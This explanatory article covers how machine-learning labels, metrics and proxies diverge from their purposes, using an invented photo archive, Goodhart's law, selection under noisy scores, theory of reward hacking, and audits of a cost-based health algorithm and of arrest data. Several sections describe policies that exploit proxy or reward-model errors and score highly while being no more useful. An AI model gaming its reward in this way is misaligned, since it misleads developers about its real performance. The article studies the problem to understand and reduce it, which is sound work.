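# How labels and descriptions made by machine learning come apart from their purposes

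## Labels, descriptions and the purposes they serve

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email, "high risk" to a patient or "boat" to a photograph. A description system writes a phrase or a few sentences instead. To build most systems of either kind, developers collect many example inputs, pair each with the output they want, and adjust a mathematical model until its outputs are close to those. Other people then use the labels and descriptions for a purpose, such as choosing patients for extra care or finding a picture. No one can train a model directly on that purpose, so developers train it on something they can record, judge it by a number computed from such records, and hope that it will also serve the purpose. It often does, but a model can score well and still be of little use.

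Suppose an archive has put 1,000 press photographs online, including one of a ferry accident that readers often look for. A classifier labels it "boat", and a captioning program describes it as "a boat on the water". Both outputs are correct and both programs score well in testing, but a reader who searches for the ferry's name or for "accident" finds nothing.

The chain from purpose to use has six steps, and something can go wrong at each.

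| Step | In the invented archive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Readers find the photograph they came for | Nobody writes the purpose down, or users have different ones |
| Construct: the property a label or description should capture | Which event the photograph records | Developers settle on a property that matters less, such as which objects are in view |
| Recorded target | Object names and captions that paid annotators typed in | The record misstates the construct or leaves part of it out |
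| Trained model | A classifier and a captioner fitted to those records | The model gets the recorded target wrong on new photographs |
| Metric: the number that judges the system | Agreement with more records of the same kind | The number counts the wrong thing, or shares the faults of the records |
| Use | A search box | People ignore the output, misread it or use it for another job |

### From a purpose to something on record

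The word "construct" comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status, through things they can, such as income. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) showed that much of machine learning relies on the same kind of substitution. School districts rate teachers' effectiveness by changes in students' test scores. COMPAS, a risk tool in the US justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Many hospital programs look for the patients with the greatest need of care by predicting who will cost the most.

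Income, test scores, arrests and costs are proxies here, meaning measurable quantities that take the place of a construct or a purpose. Every proxy relies on an assumption that can fail in a particular direction. Arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, so two equally sick patients can have very different bills. Social scientists test such assumptions when they assess construct validity. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses *Y\** for the outcome that decision-makers care about and *Y* for the one in the data. A bank may care about creditworthiness (*Y\**) and have records of loan defaults (*Y*), in which case a model trained on those records learns to predict defaults.

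People rarely choose a proxy for its validity alone. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) points out that an employer may want personable sales staff, but that it is hard to say what counts as personable and harder to measure it. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so a "good" employee becomes one with high predicted sales. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who wanted a target to be valid but also simple, portable, affordable and predictable. When a candidate target proved hard to predict, they sometimes swapped it for another. This can be reasonable, because a model that can't predict its target isn't useful. But when a target is chosen because models predict it well, they will tend to score well on it even if it has little to do with the purpose.

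The recorded target is often what a person wrote down after looking at the item. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on such annotation and interviewed ten researchers who had done it. Annotation teams mostly check quality by measuring whether annotators agree. Agreement is some evidence that a measurement is repeatable but poor evidence that it is right, because annotators can follow the same vague instruction in the same way. For example, five people told to name the main object in the ferry photograph may well all type "boat".

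The same problem affects the term "ground truth", which should mean the correct answer, known independently of the system and metric under test. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers often treat an expert's label or a majority vote as the truth. Some questions may not have a single true answer.

An accurate record can also fail to measure what its users want to know, because earlier decisions affected the outcome. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gives the example of a child-welfare hotline. Staff want to know how much danger a child faces if staff don't act on a call. But in some of the recorded cases staff did act, and some of those families got help that worked. A model that learns from all the records will therefore rate children who respond well to help as low risk, and staff who trust it may screen out calls about them.

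Staff need E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with recorded features *X*. A model trained on the full records estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under staff's past decisions about whether to intervene. Training only on cases that received no intervention fixes this if the features capture the factors that influenced both those decisions and the outcomes, and if cases of every relevant kind sometimes went without intervention.

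Zhang and Coston asked eleven language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for problems of this sort. Without a hint, none of the six older models made the repair in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. The five newer models made it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In another 57% of child-welfare responses, they mentioned the problem in prose but didn't fix it in the code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the repair rate rose to 99–100%, so the models could code the repair when told how.

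### Scoring the model

Even when the target is right, a model can make mistakes, such as overlooking a boat in fog or calling a pier a boat. More data can reduce these errors, but according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "a poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data." *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave them, and it seldom picks women. Collecting more data on women doesn't help him, because the ratings themselves were skewed.

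Several standard metrics measure ordinary error. Suppose 120 of the archive's 1,000 photographs contain a boat, and the classifier labels 100 photographs "boat", 96 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of the labels that are right: 96 out of 100, or 0.96.
- Recall is the share of the real cases that the classifier caught: 96 out of 120, or 0.80.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 97%, only nine points above the 88% that a program would reach by never applying the label. Google warns in its guide for developers that when a label applies to one item in a hundred, a useless model that always answers "no" scores 99%.

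Precision and recall depend on a threshold. Most classifiers compute a score for each item and apply the label if the score is above the threshold. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't require choosing a threshold. Google's *Classification* explains it as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three boat pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two other pictures score 0.6 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a boat picture with a non-boat picture. The boat picture has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

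All these numbers measure how well the classifier matches the recorded labels. When the reader who wants the ferry accident eventually tries "boat", the archive returns 100 photographs, only one of which is the right one. For this reader, recall is 1 and precision is 0.01. The classifier and the formulas are the same as before, but what counts as a correct answer has changed. The label did spare the reader 900 photographs, but 0.96 is a poor guide to how much it helped. Divergence is this gap between how well a system does on its proxy and how well it serves its purpose.

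More testing of the same kind will not reveal the gap. Passi and Barocas observe that if the training and test data carry the same mistaken labels, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes. Similarly, if the captioner's metric counts the words that a caption shares with the annotators' captions, "a boat on the water" will score very well, and a caption that names the ferry and the accident may score worse.

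Even when a model predicts a suitable target and its accuracy is measured fairly, its predictions may not serve their purpose. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which predictions did not bring the intended benefit. Wisconsin schools use an early-warning system to predict which students will drop out, but an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on student success. In a large pilot, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended job programs for unemployed people. But in a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising program built on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. People also use systems for purposes they were not built for. Suresh and Guttag mention courts that used predictions of future crime to help decide the length of a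 sentence.

### Labels and descriptions for the inside of a network

Besides photographs and patients, which people can observe directly, researchers label and describe what happens inside neural networks, the models behind most current AI systems. A network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are called its activations. A unit is one of these numbers, such as the output of a single artificial neuron.

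*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked recognizable patterns, such as quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

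A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second model meant to separate them. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of features from a large learned dictionary, and it is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately while using few features at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a handful of active features accounts for each activation. The strength of a feature is a single number, so a feature also counts as a unit.

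A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. A researcher could build one for refusal by recording a language model's activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers, then training the probe to tell the two apart. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that a good probe shows that information about a property is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. A flexible probe may even succeed by memorizing its training examples.

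Description systems differ in what they take as input. An image captioner takes a picture and writes a sentence about it. Developers usually train it on pictures that people have captioned, and anyone can check its caption by looking at the picture.

Other systems describe a single unit. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and have a language model write a phrase for what those inputs share. They then commonly score the phrase by how well it predicts the unit's activity. For networks that process images, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes feeding in a blank white picture, activating the feature artificially, and having the attached language model describe the effect.

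A verbalizer describes a whole activation in several sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, a model that turns the text back into an activation. The paper calls the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and reports its quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect.

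That number is a proxy, and it can diverge from its purpose more easily than the annotators' label "boat" can. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so the company counts an explanation as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. A text could in principle pass that test and still mislead a human reader.

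### Training on a score

The verbalizer is also trained differently from a classifier that copies annotators' labels. No one can supply it with the right description, so its developers use reinforcement learning, which is training on a score. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, each action may change the state it is in, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a captioner, the state is the picture plus the words so far, an action is the next word, and the reward can be the finished caption's score on a metric. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward, so any behavior that raises the score becomes more likely, including behavior the developers never had in mind.

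A proxy can be reasonable until a model is trained to optimize it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal was to cut total commute time, and the proxy was average speed. When the self-driving cars drove much as people do, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Reinforcement learning on speed broke this correlation, and commutes ended up longer than with the human-like cars. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary "base" policy, but doing worse on the true goal than that policy did. This is closely related to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

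The hospital programs that predicted costs had a different problem, because their mismatch was in the billing records before anyone trained a model. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have reproduced it. The archive could have both problems. The label "boat" was too coarse for its readers from the start. If the archive then trained its captioner heavily on word overlap, the program might learn to write "a boat on the water" for any picture with a horizon, and a small initial mismatch would grow with training.

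More and better examples reduce ordinary error. If the records don't match the purpose, the model needs a different target or a check against an outcome the records leave out. If the mismatch grows under optimization, training can penalize the policy for straying from the base policy. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, this penalty kept the true reward from collapsing. It limits how far training can exploit a proxy, but it cannot fix a label that doesn't suit its purpose, such as "boat" when the purpose requires "ferry accident".

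## Theory of how a proxy separates from its purpose

Psychologists worried about proxies long before machine learning, because many traits, such as anxiety, have no trustworthy record to check a test against. For such traits, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed writing down what the theory of a construct implies about things people can observe, then checking whether the test scores behave accordingly. They called this web of implications a nomological network. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

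Scores on a test said to measure proneness to anxiety might correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they failed an exam. Anxiety would explain this, but ambitious students might sweat too. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, the results support anxiety and make ambition an unlikely explanation.

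Researchers can sometimes put rough bounds on how much of a test's variation reflects the quality it is meant to measure. If creativity by definition excludes knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores comes from something other than creativity, which leaves at most 84% for creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, that suggests creativity accounts for at least 36% (0.60 squared).

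### Agreement between measures

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets two requirements for validating a measure. Convergent validity means different methods of measuring the same construct agree. Discriminant validity means a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. Both are needed because every test measures a trait by a particular method, and two tests can agree just because they share the method.

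In one example, schoolchildren rated their classmates and also took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy scores from the word-association test. The ratings apparently recorded a general opinion of each child. Measurements that don't rely on opinion can have the same problem. When researchers used an activity wheel to measure drives in animals, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as strongly as repeated measurements of the same drive.

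Jacobs and Wallach brought these tests to machine learning. They note that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other risk tools that count arrests, and that this agreement would give a false sense of security. They also ask for predictive validity, meaning that scores predict related things not included in the model. For example, an auditor can check whether patients with equal risk scores are equally ill.

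Measures of text have the same weakness. Researchers often turn documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts, and call the distance between two embeddings "novelty" or "creativity". *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use nearly identical distance measures for different and sometimes contradictory constructs. Suppose an embedding has one part **c** for the construct and another **z** for topic, style and length. The squared distance between two documents is then |Δ**c**|² + |Δ**z**|², so an old idea in new jargon can look novel. Real embeddings don't keep the two parts separate. The paper shows that, in a standard model with normally distributed factors, any rotation that mixes **c** with **z** fits the texts equally well. Researchers therefore can't tell which direction stands for novelty from the texts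 alone, without further assumptions or experiments.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot expose a wrong proxy

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, labelled examples kept out of training. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that the error rate on these examples is a good estimate of the error rate on new data of the same kind. But new data are of the same kind only if their labels come from the same source.

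*f*(*X*) is the prediction, *Y* is again the value recorded in the data, and *Y\** is what users need. The test estimates how often *f*(*X*) = *Y*, and this calculation doesn't use *Y\**.

With yes-or-no labels, a classifier's test score only limits how far its accuracy for the purpose can differ from that of the labels. Suppose the classifier matches 95% of held-out labels, and let *q* be the share of recorded labels that are right for the purpose. The share of predictions that are right for the purpose must then be within five points of *q*. That share is at least 94% if *q* is 99%, and between 65% and 75% if *q* is 70%. Testing on a million more items would make the 95% figure more precise but would not help estimate *q*.

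Hiring more annotators removes only some of the error in labels. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) model a label as the truth plus errors from the item, the annotator's habits and passing distraction. Averaging over many annotators can cancel the errors that differ between people, but not the error from the item, because everyone sees the same confusing item. A model trained on the averages learns that error along with the truth, which raises its score on held-out labels.

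### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law goes back to a 1975 paper on monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. Donald Campbell formulated a similar law, that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

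*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise and occurs with any imperfect measure. An archive that keeps the highest-scoring captions selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happened to raise the score.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy worked. Press photographs with higher "boat" scores may well show clearer boats. But a program that searches all possible pixel patterns for the highest score may find an image that resembles no photograph, and no one has reason to trust the score of such an image.

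In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the proxy without changing whatever linked it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example: long answers tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good. In the archive, annotators who know about an event may write longer captions. If the archive then requires at least thirty words, the captions will get longer, but the annotators won't know any more about the event.

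*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people or agents with their own goals. If photo agencies earn a fee whenever a reader opens a picture, and learn that readers search for "accident", some will put that label on all their pictures.

### Selecting on a noisy score

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let *V* be a caption's value to readers and *P* = *V* + *E* its score, where *V* and the error *E* are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Since *V* and *E* play identical roles in the sum, each accounts for half of it on average:

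E[*V* | *P* = *p*] = *p* / 2

Suppose the archive keeps the top 1% of captions by score. The top 1% of a standard normal variable has a mean of about 2.67. *P* has variance 2, so its mean in the top 1% is √2 times as large, about 3.77. The mean *V* of these captions, which is what readers get, is half that, about 1.88. Selecting on *V* itself would give a mean *V* of 2.67, so selecting on the proxy achieves about 71% of the possible gain.

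*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as probably the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects the expectation. Here the correction is to halve every score. This gives forecasts that are right on average, but it leaves the captions in the same order, so the archive still picks the same ones. The correction changes the selection only if some scores are noisier than others.

### When the errors have heavy tails

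With normal errors, stricter selection always helps, even if the gain is smaller than the proxy suggests. It can stop helping if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance of 1.

| Captions kept, by score | Normal errors: mean *P* | Normal errors: mean *V* | Heavy-tailed errors: mean *P* | Heavy-tailed errors: mean *V* | Mean *V* if selecting on *V* |
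|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.5 | 1.24 | 2.4 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.8 | 1.88 | 4.6 | 1.22 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.8 | 2.38 | 9.2 | 0.53 | 3.37 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.6 | 2.80 | 19.4 | 0.24 | 3.96 |

In the heavy-tailed case the scores keep rising, but *V* peaks at about 1.40, when the archive keeps the top 3 or 4%, and then falls back towards its overall average of 0. A very high sum of two normal variables usually means that both are fairly high, but with heavy-tailed errors it usually comes from one enormous error, and the caption is probably ordinary.

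Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that *V* returns to its average in the limit under these conditions:

- *V* and *E* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean.
- *E* is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent draws have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible.
- The tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter than that of *E*. Formally, for some *k* > 1, *tᵏ* Pr(*V* > *t*) / Pr(*E* > *t*) goes to 0 as *t* grows.

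They also proved that if *V* and *E* are independent, *V* has a finite mean but no upper limit, and the tail of *E* is thinner than any exponential, then strict enough selection makes the mean *V* as large as one likes.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the range of cases as three regimes. In the benign regime, the goal has the heavier tail and optimization stays useful. In the weak regime, further optimization becomes useless, and in the strong regime, it does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain families of increasingly optimized outputs, a bounded true reward changes direction at most once. Under those conditions, a developer who sees the true reward start to fall shouldn't expect it to recover with more optimization.

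The assumption most likely to fail is independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which *V* is standard normal and the error is also normal, with variance 4, but occurs only when *V* is between −1 and 1. The errors have light tails and average zero at every value of *V*. Yet the highest scores nearly all go to items in that middling range, so the mean *V* stops growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the highest scores favor the top of the range, but the point stands.)

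In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model on the scores of a reward model, which is itself trained on human judgments. They usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the trained model, or policy, stray from those of the base model. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward for almost no penalty while being no more useful than the base model. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output whose reward is far too high. They add that the KL penalty has this weakness even when it compares the states that policies visit, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, instead of their actions.

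To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal overall, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but the ones they found were too improbable under the base model for a policy to exploit without moving far from that model. This is decent evidence for light tails, although they measured the total score, not the error, and could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

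If the errors were also independent, training against such models should have been safe. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true performance eventually declines. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and value are dependent, so whatever gives a text an undeservedly high score may also make it worse. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can misstate the goal. For example, a trading program with bounded rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

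### When no policy can game a proxy

A developer might hope to avoid these questions by choosing a proxy that optimization can never turn against the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one exists. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and *J*₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

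*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Moving from policy π′ to policy π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. So a reward can sometimes safely leave out something the owner values, but a small change to the reward can make it hackable.

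Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, assuming the true reward isn't constant. The proof is roughly that if policies A and B tie on the proxy but A is truly better, some tiny adjustment to B will raise its proxy reward above A's while A remains truly better, so the proxy is hackable. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered, because there is still room for tiny adjustments.

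Skalse and colleagues stated that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. The condition rules out sets of only two policies, whose visit counts always lie on one line. If one of the two is truly better, any proxy that isn't constant either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverses them, which makes it hackable.

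An archive that picks one of five finished captioning programs is choosing from a finite set. If it trains a captioner instead, it adjusts probabilities continuously, so the negative result applies. Even for a finite set, the theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, and the archive may be using a different one.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, even though no one expects training to produce such a policy. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a definition that counts only equivalent rewards as unhackable doesn't separate reasonable proxies from unreasonable ones. They instead define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing a correlated proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback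 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as *J*₁(π̂) < *J*₁(π₀), where *J*₁ is the expected true reward, π̂ is the policy that maximizes the proxy and π₀ is the base policy.

Some newer theory studies how far a flawed proxy can be optimized before it fails. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

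### How large the gap is

None of these theorems gives the size of the divergence in a particular system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not even tell you whether the resulting policy does good or harm. The selection results are more specific, but to use them you need to know the distributions of *V* and *E* and the dependence between them, which you can't get from the scores alone.

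An ordinary validation study may not supply them either. *P* and *V* have a correlation of 0.71 in both halves of the table, so a researcher who compared scores with readers' judgments on a few hundred random captions could easily fail to tell the two cases apart. But in the top 0.01%, the mean *V* is 2.80 in one case and 0.24 in the other. To detect this difference, the researcher would have to take captions from the very top of the ranking and measure their value to readers without relying on the score.

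## Audits of deployed classifiers against a second outcome

Auditors can sometimes use existing records to measure how well a classifier that scores people serves its purpose. They need the scores that a system in use gave people, the outcome its developers trained it to predict, and a second outcome closer to the purpose. They then compare people with equal scores and check whether some groups fare worse on the second outcome.

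Let *R* be the score, *H* the second outcome, and A and B two groups of people. The score means the same thing for both groups if, at every value *r*,

E[*H* | *R* = *r*, A] = E[*H* | *R* = *r*, B]

This is a form of calibration, meaning that scores match later outcomes. Developers can run the same check with the recorded target *Y* in place of *H*, and a score may pass one check and fail the other. Auditors compare groups because a proxy that misstates *H* equally for everyone can still rank people correctly. For example, if every patient's bill understated their illness by the same proportion, a hospital that ranked patients by cost would still find the sickest.

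### Costs in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of this kind. It examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce because they are expensive. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

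The health systems wanted to enroll the patients who would benefit most, and they assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. The algorithm's maker used total medical costs over the next year as a measure of need. The algorithm predicted these costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues linked each score to the patient's costs and health in the following year. They measured health by the number of active chronic conditions, and also by laboratory results and blood pressure.

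Black and White patients with the same score had similar later costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

Both results can be true because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

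To express the gap as a number of places, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% doesn't predict what a better algorithm would do, because the simulation relied on patients' race and on their health in the coming year, which no hospital knows when it enrolls them.

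In a more practical experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, each with a different target, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
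|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice among the three targets can nearly double the share of Black patients, though a developer who looked only at the first two columns of figures might consider all three reasonable.

The algorithm's maker then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the gap was also measured in health. Still, the rest of the model was unchanged, so this is strong evidence that the label caused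 most of the gap.

### Where the errors are

A gap between two groups can arise in two ways. Black patients may more often be the kinds of patients whose illness the score understates regardless of race, or the score may understate illness more for Black patients than for similar White patients. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues separated these two causes in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), using synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had generated from the original records and released.

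They trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict each patient's number of chronic conditions. A "pocket" was a group of patients whom many of the trees sorted together. The researchers did not use race or sex to form the pockets, and they measured errors on separate records. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of conditions. They also trained two models that differed only in their label, one on costs and one on conditions.

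The converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the true average of 1.36. But it was 0.78 too low for a group of patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high for the four healthier groups. A second grouping of the records isolated the sickest 3%, for whom the score predicted an average of 4.3 conditions and the true average was 7.7.

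Both explanations for the racial gap were partly right. The hypertension pocket contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Within that pocket, the score also understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. The model trained on costs made errors in the same places. It also overstated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a comparison by race alone would not show.

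The model trained on conditions had no detectable error in any pocket, although overall it still understated the number of conditions by 0.13 more for Black patients than for White patients. This is good evidence that the label mattered, but the records are synthetic, and hospitals never used the score to predict a number of conditions. In simulations, the method tended to miss errors tied to features that don't help predict the outcome, so finding no errors doesn't rule those out.

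AEquity, a measure of how learnable each group's data are, also supports using the health label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a clear difference in AEquity between high-risk Black and White patients when high risk is based on predicted total costs, and no significant difference when it is based on predicted chronic conditions.

A hospital that can train a model only to predict costs may choose patients better by giving the model less information. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compared two models trained to predict future costs from the same synthetic records. One used all 150 available features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model identified more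 of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Using it also enrolled more Black patients.

Their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose that, among people who are alike in the other features, a feature rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome. Adding that feature to a model that is linear in it improves predictions of the proxy and worsens predictions of the true outcome. But someone has to know, or assume, how the feature relates to the true outcome, which may not be on record.

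### Re-arrest and welfare fraud

Health records contained a usable second outcome, but no one has a full record of who commits crimes. An auditor therefore can't count the new offenses of defendants with equal risk scores. Researchers can instead audit the label by checking how often a known offense leads to an arrest.

Many validations of risk tools use arrests for violent crime because police have less discretion over them than over drug or traffic arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested how well these arrests work as a proxy for offending. It used police reports from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, keeping incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The data included 9,181 murders, 103,309 rapes, 101,133 robberies and more than three million assaults.

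The chance that an offense led to an arrest varied widely by place and type of crime. Within the same state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. The usual concern about drug arrests is the reverse, that police arrest Black offenders at higher rates. Fogliato and colleagues attribute much of the gap for robbery and assault to lower arrest rates in jurisdictions where more of the offenders are Black. They suggest that police may put fewer resources into crimes with Black victims, or that residents with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less.

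In regressions meant to isolate the role of race, even the direction of the effect depended on which crimes were included, so a developer can't correct arrest data with a single factor. A tool trained on arrests can also severely underestimate the risk of reoffending for groups whose offenses seldom lead to arrest, such as sex offenders. The study covers only crimes that the police know about, so it can't show how arrests relate to all offending.

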